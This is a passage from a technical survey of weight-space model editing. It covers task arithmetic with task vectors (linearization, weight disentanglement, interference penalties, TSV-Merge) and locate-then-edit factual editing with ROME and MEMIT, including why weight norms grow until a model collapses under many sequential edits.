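In a linearized model, adding task vectors scaled by $\alpha$ changes the output on input $x$ by $\alpha\sum_t J(x)\,\tau_t$. The contributions add exactly, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the change, and subtracting a vector reverses its effect. None of these properties holds in the three-weight network. If a task vector raises each weight from 1 to 1.3, adding it raises the output by 1.20, but subtracting it lowers the output by only 0.66.

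Two tasks can still interfere when the effects of their task vectors on the output add exactly. For example, a linear model with output $ax_1+bx_2$ starts with both weights at zero. Task A requires an output of 1 on the input $(1,0)$, and task B requires an output of 1 on $(1,1)$. Running gradient descent on each task separately gives the task vectors $(1,0)$ and $(½,½)$. Their sum is $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which outputs 1.5 on A's input and 2 on B's. Scaling the sum by 0.56, the coefficient that minimizes the total squared error, changes these outputs to 0.84 and 1.12. Training on both tasks together would find $a=1$, $b=0$, which fits both perfectly.

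The tasks interfere because the tangent kernel between their inputs is 1, so learning either task changes the output on the other. If the inputs were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the kernel would be zero and the vectors would combine perfectly. With these inputs, they would also combine perfectly in the nonlinear model $a^3x_1+b^3x_2$, because each weight still affects only one task.

### Does linearity explain task arithmetic?

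Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the usual explanation on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They fine-tuned three image encoders on eight classification tasks, including recognizing car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They trained for 2,000 steps on each task with AdamW.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For addition, it shows the average accuracy after all eight vectors were combined, so higher is better. For negation, it shows the accuracy on a task after only that task's vector was subtracted, so lower is better. The coefficient for negation had to preserve at least 95 per cent of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet.

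| Method | Addition, ViT-B/32 | Addition, ViT-B/16 | Addition, ViT-L/14 | Negation, ViT-B/32 | Negation, ViT-B/16 | Negation, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning the linearized model | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

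With a single task's vector inserted, the linearized model was much less accurate on that task than the real network. Judging from the reported averages, its accuracy was about 70 per cent for ViT-B/32, compared with about 93 per cent for the real network. The gap was smaller for ViT-L/14, at roughly 84 per cent compared with 96. So fine-tuning was not lazy, though it was closer to lazy in the larger model.

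The nonlinear part of each vector's effect also contributed to the merged model. If merging had relied only on the linear part, the linearized model would have merged the tasks as well as the real network did, but on ViT-B/32 it reached only 57.1 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the real network.

After merging, the linearized ViT-B/32 kept 81.9 per cent of its single-task accuracy, while the real network kept 76.5 per cent. This share, called normalized accuracy, can be high simply because the single-task models were weak.

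### Weight disentanglement

What task arithmetic needs, according to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, is weight disentanglement. For tasks whose inputs do not overlap, it means that

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t,\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.}\end{cases}$$

This is a precise statement of what task arithmetic tries to achieve rather than an explanation of why a network achieves it. To measure how far a network falls short on two tasks, they define the disentanglement error

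$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\,\in\,\text{task }t}\big[\text{adding the other task's vector changes the predicted class}\big].$$

The error runs from 0 to 2 and doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a model that classifies badly can still have an error of zero. For ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when the coefficients exceeded 1. The low-error region was wider in the linearized model and in larger networks.

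Pretraining seems to create this property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, it reached an average accuracy of 48.5 per cent on the single tasks. Adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5 per cent, about the same as the 5.3 per cent before any training. Linearizing the model did not help. It gave 27.8 per cent on the single tasks and 3.8 per cent after adding the vectors.

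They also examined the tangent kernel of the pretrained network. The kernel's eigenfunctions are the output patterns that a linearized model combines to learn a task. If a task uses only eigenfunctions that vanish on other tasks' inputs, its task vector cannot affect those tasks. In ViT-B/32, the eigenfunctions used for satellite images were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars. This separation was considerably weaker in a randomly initialized network.

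These results are a problem for the theory of Sun and Raskutti, who derive weight disentanglement for wide transformers from their bound on the linearization error. They assume that the kernel functions from the two tasks' data are orthogonal, and they rely on their proof that pretraining, in their set-up, leaves the weights close to their random initialization. But if pretraining barely changed the kernel, it could hardly create the separation that random networks lack. Their result on negation is also weaker than it sounds, because they subtract the fine-tuning update from the fine-tuned model, which restores the pretrained one.

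### Fine-tuning the linearized model

The last row of the table comes from training the linearized model on each task, then merging the vectors within that model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy after addition by up to 5.8 percentage points (on ViT-B/16) and lowered accuracy on the removed task by up to 13.1 points (on ViT-B/32). The gain after addition was smallest on ViT-L/14, where ordinary fine-tuning was already closer to linear.

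Training vectors in the linearized model works better than inserting ordinary ones into it, mostly because the resulting single-task models are better. Ordinary vectors are trained in the real network and depend on nonlinear effects that the linearized model lacks.

The method still loses some single-task accuracy. On ViT-B/32, the reported averages imply about 90 per cent, compared with 93 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the gap is around a point or less on the other two encoders. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that each gradient takes about twice as much computation, training needs about twice the memory, and the finished model takes two to three times as long to run. The extra running time is permanent because the merged model must stay linearized and compute a Jacobian-vector product for every input.

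Linearized fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels instead of text. After the updates were added, its accuracy was 41.8 per cent, compared with 54.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. The linearized model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy (66.1 per cent against 52.2), but this reduction in interference did not make up for what it had failed to learn. The classifier needed a new, randomly initialized output layer for every task, which earlier sections linked to nonlinear fine-tuning.

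### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, explain task arithmetic through the training steps that produce the vectors. Their argument does not assume that the network is linear in its weights. Let $g_t$ and $H_t$ be the gradient and Hessian of task $t$'s loss at the pretrained weights. One step of gradient descent on all of the task's data gives

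$$\tau_t=-\eta\,g_t ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_0+\alpha\sum_t\tau_t=\theta_0-\alpha\eta\sum_t g_t .$$

The merged model is exactly the result of one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, with learning rate $\alpha\eta$.

The two procedures separate at the second step. Separate training computes task $t$'s next gradient after only that task has moved the weights, so the gradient is about $g_t-\eta H_tg_t$. In joint training all the tasks have moved them, and task $t$'s gradient is about $g_t-\alpha\eta H_t\sum_s g_s$. Adding up both steps, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel and leave

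$$\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_{\text{joint}}\approx\alpha\eta^2\sum_t H_t\Big(g_t-\alpha\sum_s g_s\Big).$$

The gap is small if the losses have little curvature or if each task's gradient is close to $\alpha$ times the total. For $k$ steps on $T$ tasks, Zhou and colleagues bound the coefficient of $\eta^2$ by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\;T\,(\alpha T+1),$$

multiplied by the largest curvature and the largest gradient along the path. Going from 2 steps to 10 raises the first factor from 1 to 45. With $\alpha=0.3$, going from 8 tasks to 20 raises the rest about fivefold.

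They also try to bound the curvature using the sizes of the weights and inputs, but the general formula cannot be right as stated. Its bound is close to zero when the activation functions are nearly linear, but even a network without activation functions has a curved loss.

The exact result does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, where an epoch normally consists of many steps on small batches. To first order, those steps add up to one full-batch step with a higher learning rate, but each step after the first starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. The error of order $\eta^2$ therefore appears within the first epoch, and an epoch of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps that contribute to it.

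With Adam, the equality fails at the first step, even on full batches. Suppose two tasks have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight. The joint gradient is 2, so Adam's first joint step lowers the weight by about $\eta$. Trained separately, the first task lowers the weight by $\eta$ and the second raises it by $\eta$, so their vectors cancel. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, lists minibatch noise, momentum and adaptive step sizes as reasons the proof does not carry over, and leaves extending the proof as an open problem.

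Even where the equality holds, the merged model can perform poorly. One joint gradient step can be too long, and it may improve performance on some tasks while reducing it on others.

### Penalties against interference

Linearized fine-tuning leaves interference between tasks to chance, but a penalty can reduce it directly. In a linearized model, adding $\alpha\tau_s$ changes the output on an input from task $t$ by $\alpha J(x)\tau_s$. The average squared change over task $t$'s data is

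$$\alpha^2\,\tau_s^{\top}G_t\,\tau_s ,$$

where $G_t$ is the average of $J(x)^{\top}J(x)$ over that data, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add this quantity to the loss when they fine-tune on task $s$. Whoever holds task $t$'s data can compute $G_t$ once, at the pretrained weights, and share it instead of the data.

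In the example with two weights, a strong penalty prevents fine-tuning on task B from changing the output on $(1,0)$, so task B's vector becomes $(0,1)$. The penalty also prevents fine-tuning on task A from changing the output on $(1,1)$, so task A's vector becomes $(1,-1)$. The vectors sum to $(1,0)$, the same result as joint training, without adjusting $\alpha$.

For real networks, Porrello and colleagues approximate $G_t$ with K-FAC and combine the matrices from all the other tasks into one set, so storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks, with 128 examples from each, took about four minutes. The table shows average accuracy after adding the eight vectors, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and with the best $\alpha$. "Attention only" means ordinary fine-tuning of only the transformer's attention layers, which Jin and colleagues proposed as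 a way to get nearly linear behaviour with less computation.

| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32, α = 1 | ViT-B/32, best α | ViT-L/14, α = 1 | ViT-L/14, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 45.3 | 84.5 |
| Attention only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 66.2 | 88.2 |
| Attention only, K-FAC penalty | 60.3 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 89.9 |
| Linearized | 76.7 | 78.8 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Linearized, diagonal penalty | 80.1 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
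| Linearized, K-FAC penalty | 85.8 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Linearized, penalty computed on other tasks' data | 85.0 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 |

Individually fine-tuned models averaged 90.9 per cent on ViT-B/32 and 93.8 on ViT-L/14, so the K-FAC penalty removed most of the loss from merging. A penalty that used only the diagonal of $G_t$ helped much less, which suggests interactions between weights in the same layer matter. The K-FAC penalty also improved negation. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the removed task fell to 3.4 per cent, compared with 9.3 for linearized fine-tuning alone, and ImageNet accuracy was about 2 points higher.

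The formula for the penalty is exact only in a linearized model. The penalty still raised the best result for attention-only fine-tuning by about 5 points on ViT-B/32, but the fine-tuned model remained very sensitive to $\alpha$.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, use a penalty that needs no information about the other tasks. For each update $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, they add a multiple of $\|\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W-I\|^2$ to the loss, which pushes the columns of $\Delta W$ towards unit length and right angles to one another. They argue that this also tends to make vectors from different tasks orthogonal, and they measured lower similarities between vectors trained this way.

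On ViT-B/32, this penalty raised accuracy after addition from 70.3 to 73.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, from 74.7 to 76.4 for linearized, and from 78.1 to 80.9 for attention-only. Attention-only fine-tuning beat linearized fine-tuning on all three encoders, with or without the penalty. In Porrello and colleagues' runs, linearized fine-tuning was slightly better than attention-only on ViT-B/32 and slightly worse on ViT-L/14, so the ranking depends on training details. For negation, linearized fine-tuning was still clearly better in Liu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because subtracting a vector in a linearized model has exactly the opposite effect to adding it.

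The normalized accuracies exaggerate the benefit of the orthogonality penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 raised normalized accuracy from 77.6 to 93.9 per cent, but absolute accuracy by only 3 points. These figures imply that average single-task accuracy fell from about 91 to 78 per cent. On ViT-L/14, Liu and colleagues interpret a normalized accuracy of 100 per cent as almost no interference, but the single-task models trained with the penalty were about 6 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

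The theoretical argument for making task vectors orthogonal relies on the linear approximation, which fails for ordinary fine-tuning of these encoders. It also assumes that the gradients on a task's inputs point in nearly the same direction as the task's vector. Without that assumption, orthogonality is not the right condition for keeping tasks from disturbing each other. In the two-weight example, the vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ are penalized because their cosine is −0.71, yet neither disturbs the other task.

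### More tasks, longer training and larger coefficients

The benefit of plain task arithmetic shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Crisostomi reports average accuracies on ViT-B/32 of 70.8 per cent with 8 tasks, 65.3 with 14 and 60.5 with 20. The added tasks were easier for the pretrained model, so the improvement over that model fell more than the accuracy did, from 22.5 points to 8.1 and then 4.4. On ViT-L/14, merging 20 tasks still beat the pretrained model by 8.8 points.

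Much of this loss is avoidable without linearizing anything. Crisostomi describes a method called TSV-Merge, which works on ordinary fine-tuned models:

1. Split each task's update to a weight matrix into its singular components, which are simple rank-one matrices ordered by size.
2. With $T$ tasks, keep only the largest $1/T$ of each task's components.
3. Adjust the directions of the remaining components so that those from different tasks are orthogonal, then add the components together.

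TSV-Merge reached 85.9 per cent accuracy on ViT-B/32 with 8 tasks, close to the best linearized result in the table above. In Porrello and colleagues' own comparison, their penalized linearized models reached a higher peak accuracy than TSV-Merge. With 20 tasks, TSV-Merge kept 84.3 per cent of single-task accuracy, while plain task arithmetic kept 66.8 per cent.

Longer fine-tuning improves the individual models but often not the merged one. On seven image datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models fine-tuned for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. According to Crisostomi, the task vector after one epoch had a cosine above 0.8 with the vector after two epochs, and above 0.6 with the vector after ten. At a cosine of 0.6, the part of the later vector at right angles to the early one is 80 per cent as long as the whole vector, so the early direction only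 partly determines the later one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the success of short training to vectors that stay close to true gradients. But short training also moves the weights less, and the disentanglement error is lower near the pretrained weights, so the smaller displacement could explain the result equally well. Shrinking fully trained vectors to the length of one-epoch vectors before merging would help distinguish the two explanations.

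In earlier work, the same group alternated short fine-tuning with merging, starting each round from the merged model. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, more frequent merging gave better results. This limits the error from any one displacement, much as taking a new expansion after each small step does, but it requires training the tasks in coordination.

The coefficient matters most for ordinary fine-tuning. With eight vectors on ViT-B/32, accuracy was 73.5 per cent at the best coefficient but 32.0 per cent at $\alpha=1$, below the pretrained model's 48.4 per cent. Using $\alpha=1$ instead of the best coefficient lowered the accuracy of linearized fine-tuning by only about 2 points, and by almost nothing with the K-FAC penalty. A developer who has no validation data for choosing $\alpha$ therefore gains much more from linearizing than the comparison at the best coefficient suggests.

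In language models, the gains from linearizing have been smaller. Porrello and colleagues merged six tasks on T5-base, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. At the best coefficient, ordinary fine-tuning reached 75.7 per cent, linearized fine-tuning 76.9 and the K-FAC penalty 78.7. The penalty computed on the other tasks' data reached 81.3, and joint training 83.6. Porrello and colleagues suggest that text may need a more accurate estimate of the curvature. The similarity of the tasks may also matter, because weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks' inputs do not overlap.

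Sun and Raskutti added pairs of task vectors on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The vector for one sentence-inference task was nearly orthogonal to the others, and the models that combined it with another vector did well, as their theory predicts. Pairs with correlated vectors also merged well, which the theory allows but doesn't explain. Because these experiments combined only two tasks at a time, they give little information about how interference builds up in a language model as more tasks are added.

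## Editing facts, once and thousands of times

Unlike task arithmetic, which reuses weight changes produced by training, locate-then-edit methods calculate a weight change from a formula so that a language model gives a new answer to a particular factual question. This usually works for a single fact, but thousands of edits in a row can destroy the model, even though each edit exactly solves its own small least-squares problem.

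### Finding where to edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran each prompt normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal activation restored to its normal value.

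Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ROME edits the second matrix, $W$. Its input vector $k$ is called the key, and its output $v=Wk$ is called the value.

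### The closed form

Suppose the key for the Space Needle is $k_*$ and the value that would make the model answer "Paris" is $v_*$. The edit needs a change $\Delta$ for which $(W+\Delta)k_*=v_*$, and it should disturb the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over keys from ordinary text, the total squared disturbance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})$. With $r=v_*-Wk_*$ for the missing part of the value, the problem is

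$$\min_\Delta\ \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_*=r .$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the minimum satisfies $\Delta C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$, so $\Delta=\Lambda k_*^{\top}C^{-1}$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, which gives

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different problem, in which $W$ should keep fitting its old values. Their problem has the same solution if pretraining left $W$ at the best least-squares fit. Minimizing the change in outputs, as here, doesn't require that assumption.

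For example, take keys with two components and a layer with one output. Ordinary text uses the first component much more, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The new key is $(1,1)$, and the output on it has to rise by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is $(½,½)$, which also raises the output on the common key $(1,0)$ by ½. ROME's change is about $(0.01,\,0.99)$, which raises the output on the common key by only 0.01 but raises the output on the rare key $(0,1)$ more, by 0.99.

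MEMIT, the later method that writes many facts at once, uses the same idea with a softer condition. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only penalizes the squared error. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the missing parts of their values, MEMIT minimizes $\|R-\Delta K_1\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C_0\Delta^{\top})$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

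$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb E[kk^{\top}],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count. A typical value is 15,000.

A single edit then makes only a fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the required change, where $h=k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the two-component example, with $C_0=C$, that is about half. MEMIT partly makes up for this by editing several layers in turn. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it edits six. The target is a sixth of the change at the first layer, a fifth of what remains at the next, and so on, with all the rest at the last.

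Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. Accuracy on questions about those facts rose from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, and accuracy on rephrased versions of the questions was 89.7 per cent after the edit. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed, going from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent.

### What is exact and what is approximate

The edited layer is exactly linear in $W$, so ROME's edit makes it map $k_*$ to $v_*$ however large the change is. The approximations arise outside that layer.

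Nobody has a list of the old keys the model relies on, so editing methods estimate $\mathbb E[kk^{\top}]$ from a sample of text. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that the usual sample for GPT-J is 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. Directions that rarely appear in this sample get little protection from edits.

A subject's key depends on the words before the subject, so ROME computes the new key by averaging over 50 random openings. The constraint then holds exactly for the average key but only roughly in any actual sentence.

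No formula gives the layer output that makes a model produce "Paris", so ROME and MEMIT search for this target value by gradient descent through the real network. They adjust the layer's output until the new answer becomes likely. The result is reliable only for prompts like those used in the search.

The layers after the edited one keep the same weights, but their inputs change. The least-squares problem measures disturbance at the edited layer's output, and a small disturbance there may have a large effect on the final answer.

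A linear approximation of the later layers would probably be poor, because the changes MEMIT searches for are not small compared with the hidden state, the vector that the model passes from layer to layer. For GPT-J, the usual limit on the change is 0.75 times the length of that vector. MEMIT avoids the approximation for the edited prompt by running the real network during the search, but this doesn't control what the later layers do with other inputs.

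### When a single edit fails

Occasionally, a single ROME edit breaks a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls such edits "disabling edits" and finds MEMIT more robust to them.

ROME's exact constraint may be part of the reason. In the two-component example, suppose the new key is $(1,\,0.1)$, close to the common key $(1,0)$. To raise the output by 1 on the new key but not on the common one, ROME needs the weight change $(0.5,\,5)$, which also raises the output on the rare key $(0,1)$ by 5. MEMIT's change for the same key is about $(0.01,\,0.1)$, which does little damage but achieves only 2 per cent of the edit.

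Edits also leave out many consequences of the new fact. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may not mention it when asked about landmarks in Paris. This happens because the edit is tied to the key for "Space Needle", and that question produces the key for "Paris".

Questions that combine the new fact with another one are also difficult. For example, if an edit changes a video game's publisher from Sega to 2K Games, the publisher's parent company should become Take-Two Interactive. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions after 100 successive edits. MEMIT reached 14.5 per cent accuracy and AlphaEdit, a newer method, reached 16.2 per cent. Some of the shortfall may come from the models' general difficulty with such questions.

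The standard scores can make editing look better than it is. On CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts for the model to adopt, an edit usually counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output neither. A ruined model therefore scores about 50 per cent. After 20,877 MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B scored 51.0 per cent on the new facts. zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, requires the right answer to be the model's top prediction. In a separate run of 19,086 edits on zsRE, Llama-3-8B scored 0.95 per cent.

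A stricter test on CounterFact requires the new answer to be the model's first choice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* to test Llama-3 after 300 edits with their own method. The model gave the new answer to 99.3 per cent of the original prompts but only 71.5 per cent of the rephrased ones. Even this test supplies all the text up to the answer, whereas in normal use the model writes much of that text itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that recent work has questioned the standard tests, and leave the newer ones for later research.

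### Larger weights and larger targets

Real edits arrive over time, so each one changes weights that earlier edits have already altered, as with successive deletions. Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times. Accuracy on the edited questions ended at 21.0 per cent, lower than before any editing, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent. In the 2024 study of disabling edits, GPT-J lost just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but its answers about neighbouring facts still got steadily worse with MEMIT.

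Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace the collapse to a feedback loop between the weights and the target values. The simplest case has $C$ equal to the identity matrix. Any matrix $W$ can be split into the part that acts along $k_*$, with squared size $\|Wk_*\|^2/\|k_*\|^2$, and the part that acts on directions perpendicular to $k_*$. ROME's edit replaces the first part and leaves the second alone. The squared norm of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) therefore changes by an exact amount:

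$$\|W+\Delta\|^2-\|W\|^2=\frac{\|v_*\|^2-\|Wk_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}.$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured both values during editing and found that their average squared lengths rose roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, with the new values growing faster. Each edit therefore adds a nearly constant percentage to the squared norm, so the norm grows exponentially. If each edit added 0.1 per cent to the squared norm, the norm itself would grow 1.6-fold in 1,000 edits and about 150-fold in 10,000.

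It makes sense for target values to grow with the weights, because the search for a new value starts from the current output $Wk$. MEMIT's limit on the change doesn't prevent this growth, because the limit is a fixed fraction of the hidden state's norm and rises with it.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits, applied 100 at a time. The last column shows the same run with a method that protects the matrix's largest singular directions.

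| Edits | MEMIT | MEMIT with protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156.5 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161.4 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

The norm rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold in the next 8,000. If the early rate had continued, the final norm would have been over 40 billion, so exponential growth describes at most the early part of this run. Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied edits one at a time and found that GPT-J had already collapsed after 1,600 MEMIT edits, so most of the table probably describes a broken model.

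The matrix's norm grew almost 200-fold, but the sum of the absolute values of its entries grew less than sixfold, so a small share of the entries must have become extremely large.

### Linear, logarithmic or exponential growth

Liu, Liu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the rate of growth. They prove worst-case bounds for three ways of handling earlier edits:

- If the editor ignores them, the norm can grow linearly with the number of edits.
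- If it adds the earlier keys to $C_0$, so that new edits disturb them less, the norm grows at most logarithmically.
- If it solves for all the edits together each time, starting from the original weights, the norm stays below a fixed limit.

A layer with one weight shows where these rates come from. Suppose the key is always 1 and every edit has a target change of 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds $1/(\lambda+1)$ to the weight each time. If $C_0$ includes the earlier keys, the $s$-th edit adds only $1/(\lambda+s)$. Solving for all $t$ edits together gives a total change of $t/(\lambda+t)$. The table gives the totals after 10,000 edits.

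| Treatment of earlier edits | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=15{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| Added to $C_0$ | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| Solved together | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The first column shows the three rates clearly, but with MEMIT's usual $\lambda$ the three methods barely differ over 10,000 edits. The bounds alone therefore don't explain why the methods differ so much in practice. Edited subjects may rely on directions that ordinary text seldom uses, where old keys constrain the update less, and this would widen the gap. Or the requested changes may not stay the same size.

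That possibility also reconciles the linear bound with the exponential growth in *Norm Anchors*. Liu, Liu and colleagues assume that the missing part of the value, $r$, never exceeds a fixed length $c$. The new value is then at most $c$ longer than the old one, so by the exact equation for the norm, the norm grows at most linearly, by no more than $c/\|k\|$ per edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead find that the squared length of the new value grows in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, which gives exponential growth under the same equation.

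Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on $r$ and the keys can rise with the weights when a model is close to collapse. The logarithmic bound depends on these limits too. If $r$ grew in proportion to the weights, the same argument would allow the norm to grow as a power of the number of edits. In their experiments, the norm under MEMIT with earlier keys added to $C_0$ rose steeply after about 6,000 edits, just as the model's scores fell sharply.

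### Solving for all the edits together

The third method avoids this problem because it computes the keys and target values in the original model, so later edits can't inflate them. It doesn't need to store every edit, because the running sums $A_j=C_0+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}$ and $B_j=\sum_i r_ik_i^{\top}$ contain everything it needs. The new weights are $W_0+B_jA_j^{-1}$, or equivalently

$$W_{j+1}=W_j+(v_{j+1}-W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

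An editor that adds earlier keys to $C_0$ uses this same formula if, like MEMIT, it measures the missing part of the value at the current weights. The two methods then differ only in where the keys and target values come from, which fits the feedback explanation well. In the three-weight network, taking a new expansion after every step removed most of the error, but here, starting each search from the latest weights can add to the drift that causes the damage.

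Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. The success rate on the new facts was 98.8 per cent after 1,000 edits and 91.3 per cent after all 10,000. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent over the same stretch. The norms of four of the five edited matrices rose by at most 12 per cent, while the norm of the fifth rose from 170 to 212. The bound therefore doesn't mean that the norms have stopped growing after 10,000 edits.

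Even rounding errors matter over so many steps. Updating $A_j^{-1}$ and the weights from their previous values lowered final success from 91.3 to 81.2 per cent. Recalculating both from the running sums avoided this loss.

The equivalence with batch editing is exact only if each layer has its own independent targets. In the original MEMIT procedure, editing one layer changes the keys of the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested their method in that setting, where it did better with target values from the current model (93.8 per cent) than from the original one (89.7 per cent). Taking target values from the current model therefore doesn't always cause a collapse within 10,000 edits, at least when the editor keeps a full record of earlier edits and recalculates from the original weights.

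### Four ways to limit the damage

AlphaEdit restricts edits to key directions that ordinary text doesn't use. It multiplies the update by a projection $P$ that removes every other direction, so the outputs for ordinary keys stay the same. In the two-component example, the change for the key $(1,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$, with no effect on $(1,0)$. Liu, Liu and colleagues show that MEMIT's formula approaches this one as the weight on old keys goes to infinity. In practice, ordinary text uses most directions at least a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used ones as unused.

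In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, AlphaEdit collapsed after about 4,000 edits and MEMIT after 400. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit collapsed after 17,000 edits and MEMIT after 1,600. They define collapse as the first checkpoint at which a combined score for new facts, rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts is 60 or lower. AlphaEdit's projection delays the loop but does not stop the target values from growing.

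Other methods constrain the size of the weight change. ENCORE penalizes the norm of the change and stops the search for a target value early. On a stream of real changes to Wikidata, it collapsed after about 25,000 edits, and by 32,541 edits its average score was 3.8 per cent. Methods that trim each update after calculating it, such as PRUNE and RECT, did much worse. On Llama-3 both collapsed after 400 edits, lasting no longer than MEMIT. Each update may be smaller, but the next target still depends on weights that earlier edits have enlarged.

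Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, protects the largest singular directions of the original matrix by removing every part of an update that reads from or writes to them. Keeping only the largest components, which made up 5 per cent of the sum of singular values, preserved about 63 per cent of Llama-3's performance on four language tasks. Random changes to these directions did far more harm than equally large changes elsewhere. After 10,000 edits, models with this protection kept on average 86 per cent of their original performance on general language tasks, while the performance of models edited with MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits.

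These results do not prove that damage to the large directions causes the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3, performance began to fall quickly after about 1,000 edits, but the protected part as a whole became sharply less similar to its original state only after about 1,500. REVIVE also shrinks every update by removing part of it, so a comparison with updates shrunk equally in all directions would show how much the choice of directions matters.

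Norm anchoring keeps the length of the target value constant. Before an experiment, Liu, Zhu and colleagues make 1,000 trial edits on the original model to find the typical length of a new value. They then rescale every later target to that length without changing its direction. If the weights become too large, the old value is on average longer than the new one, so the next edit shrinks the matrix.

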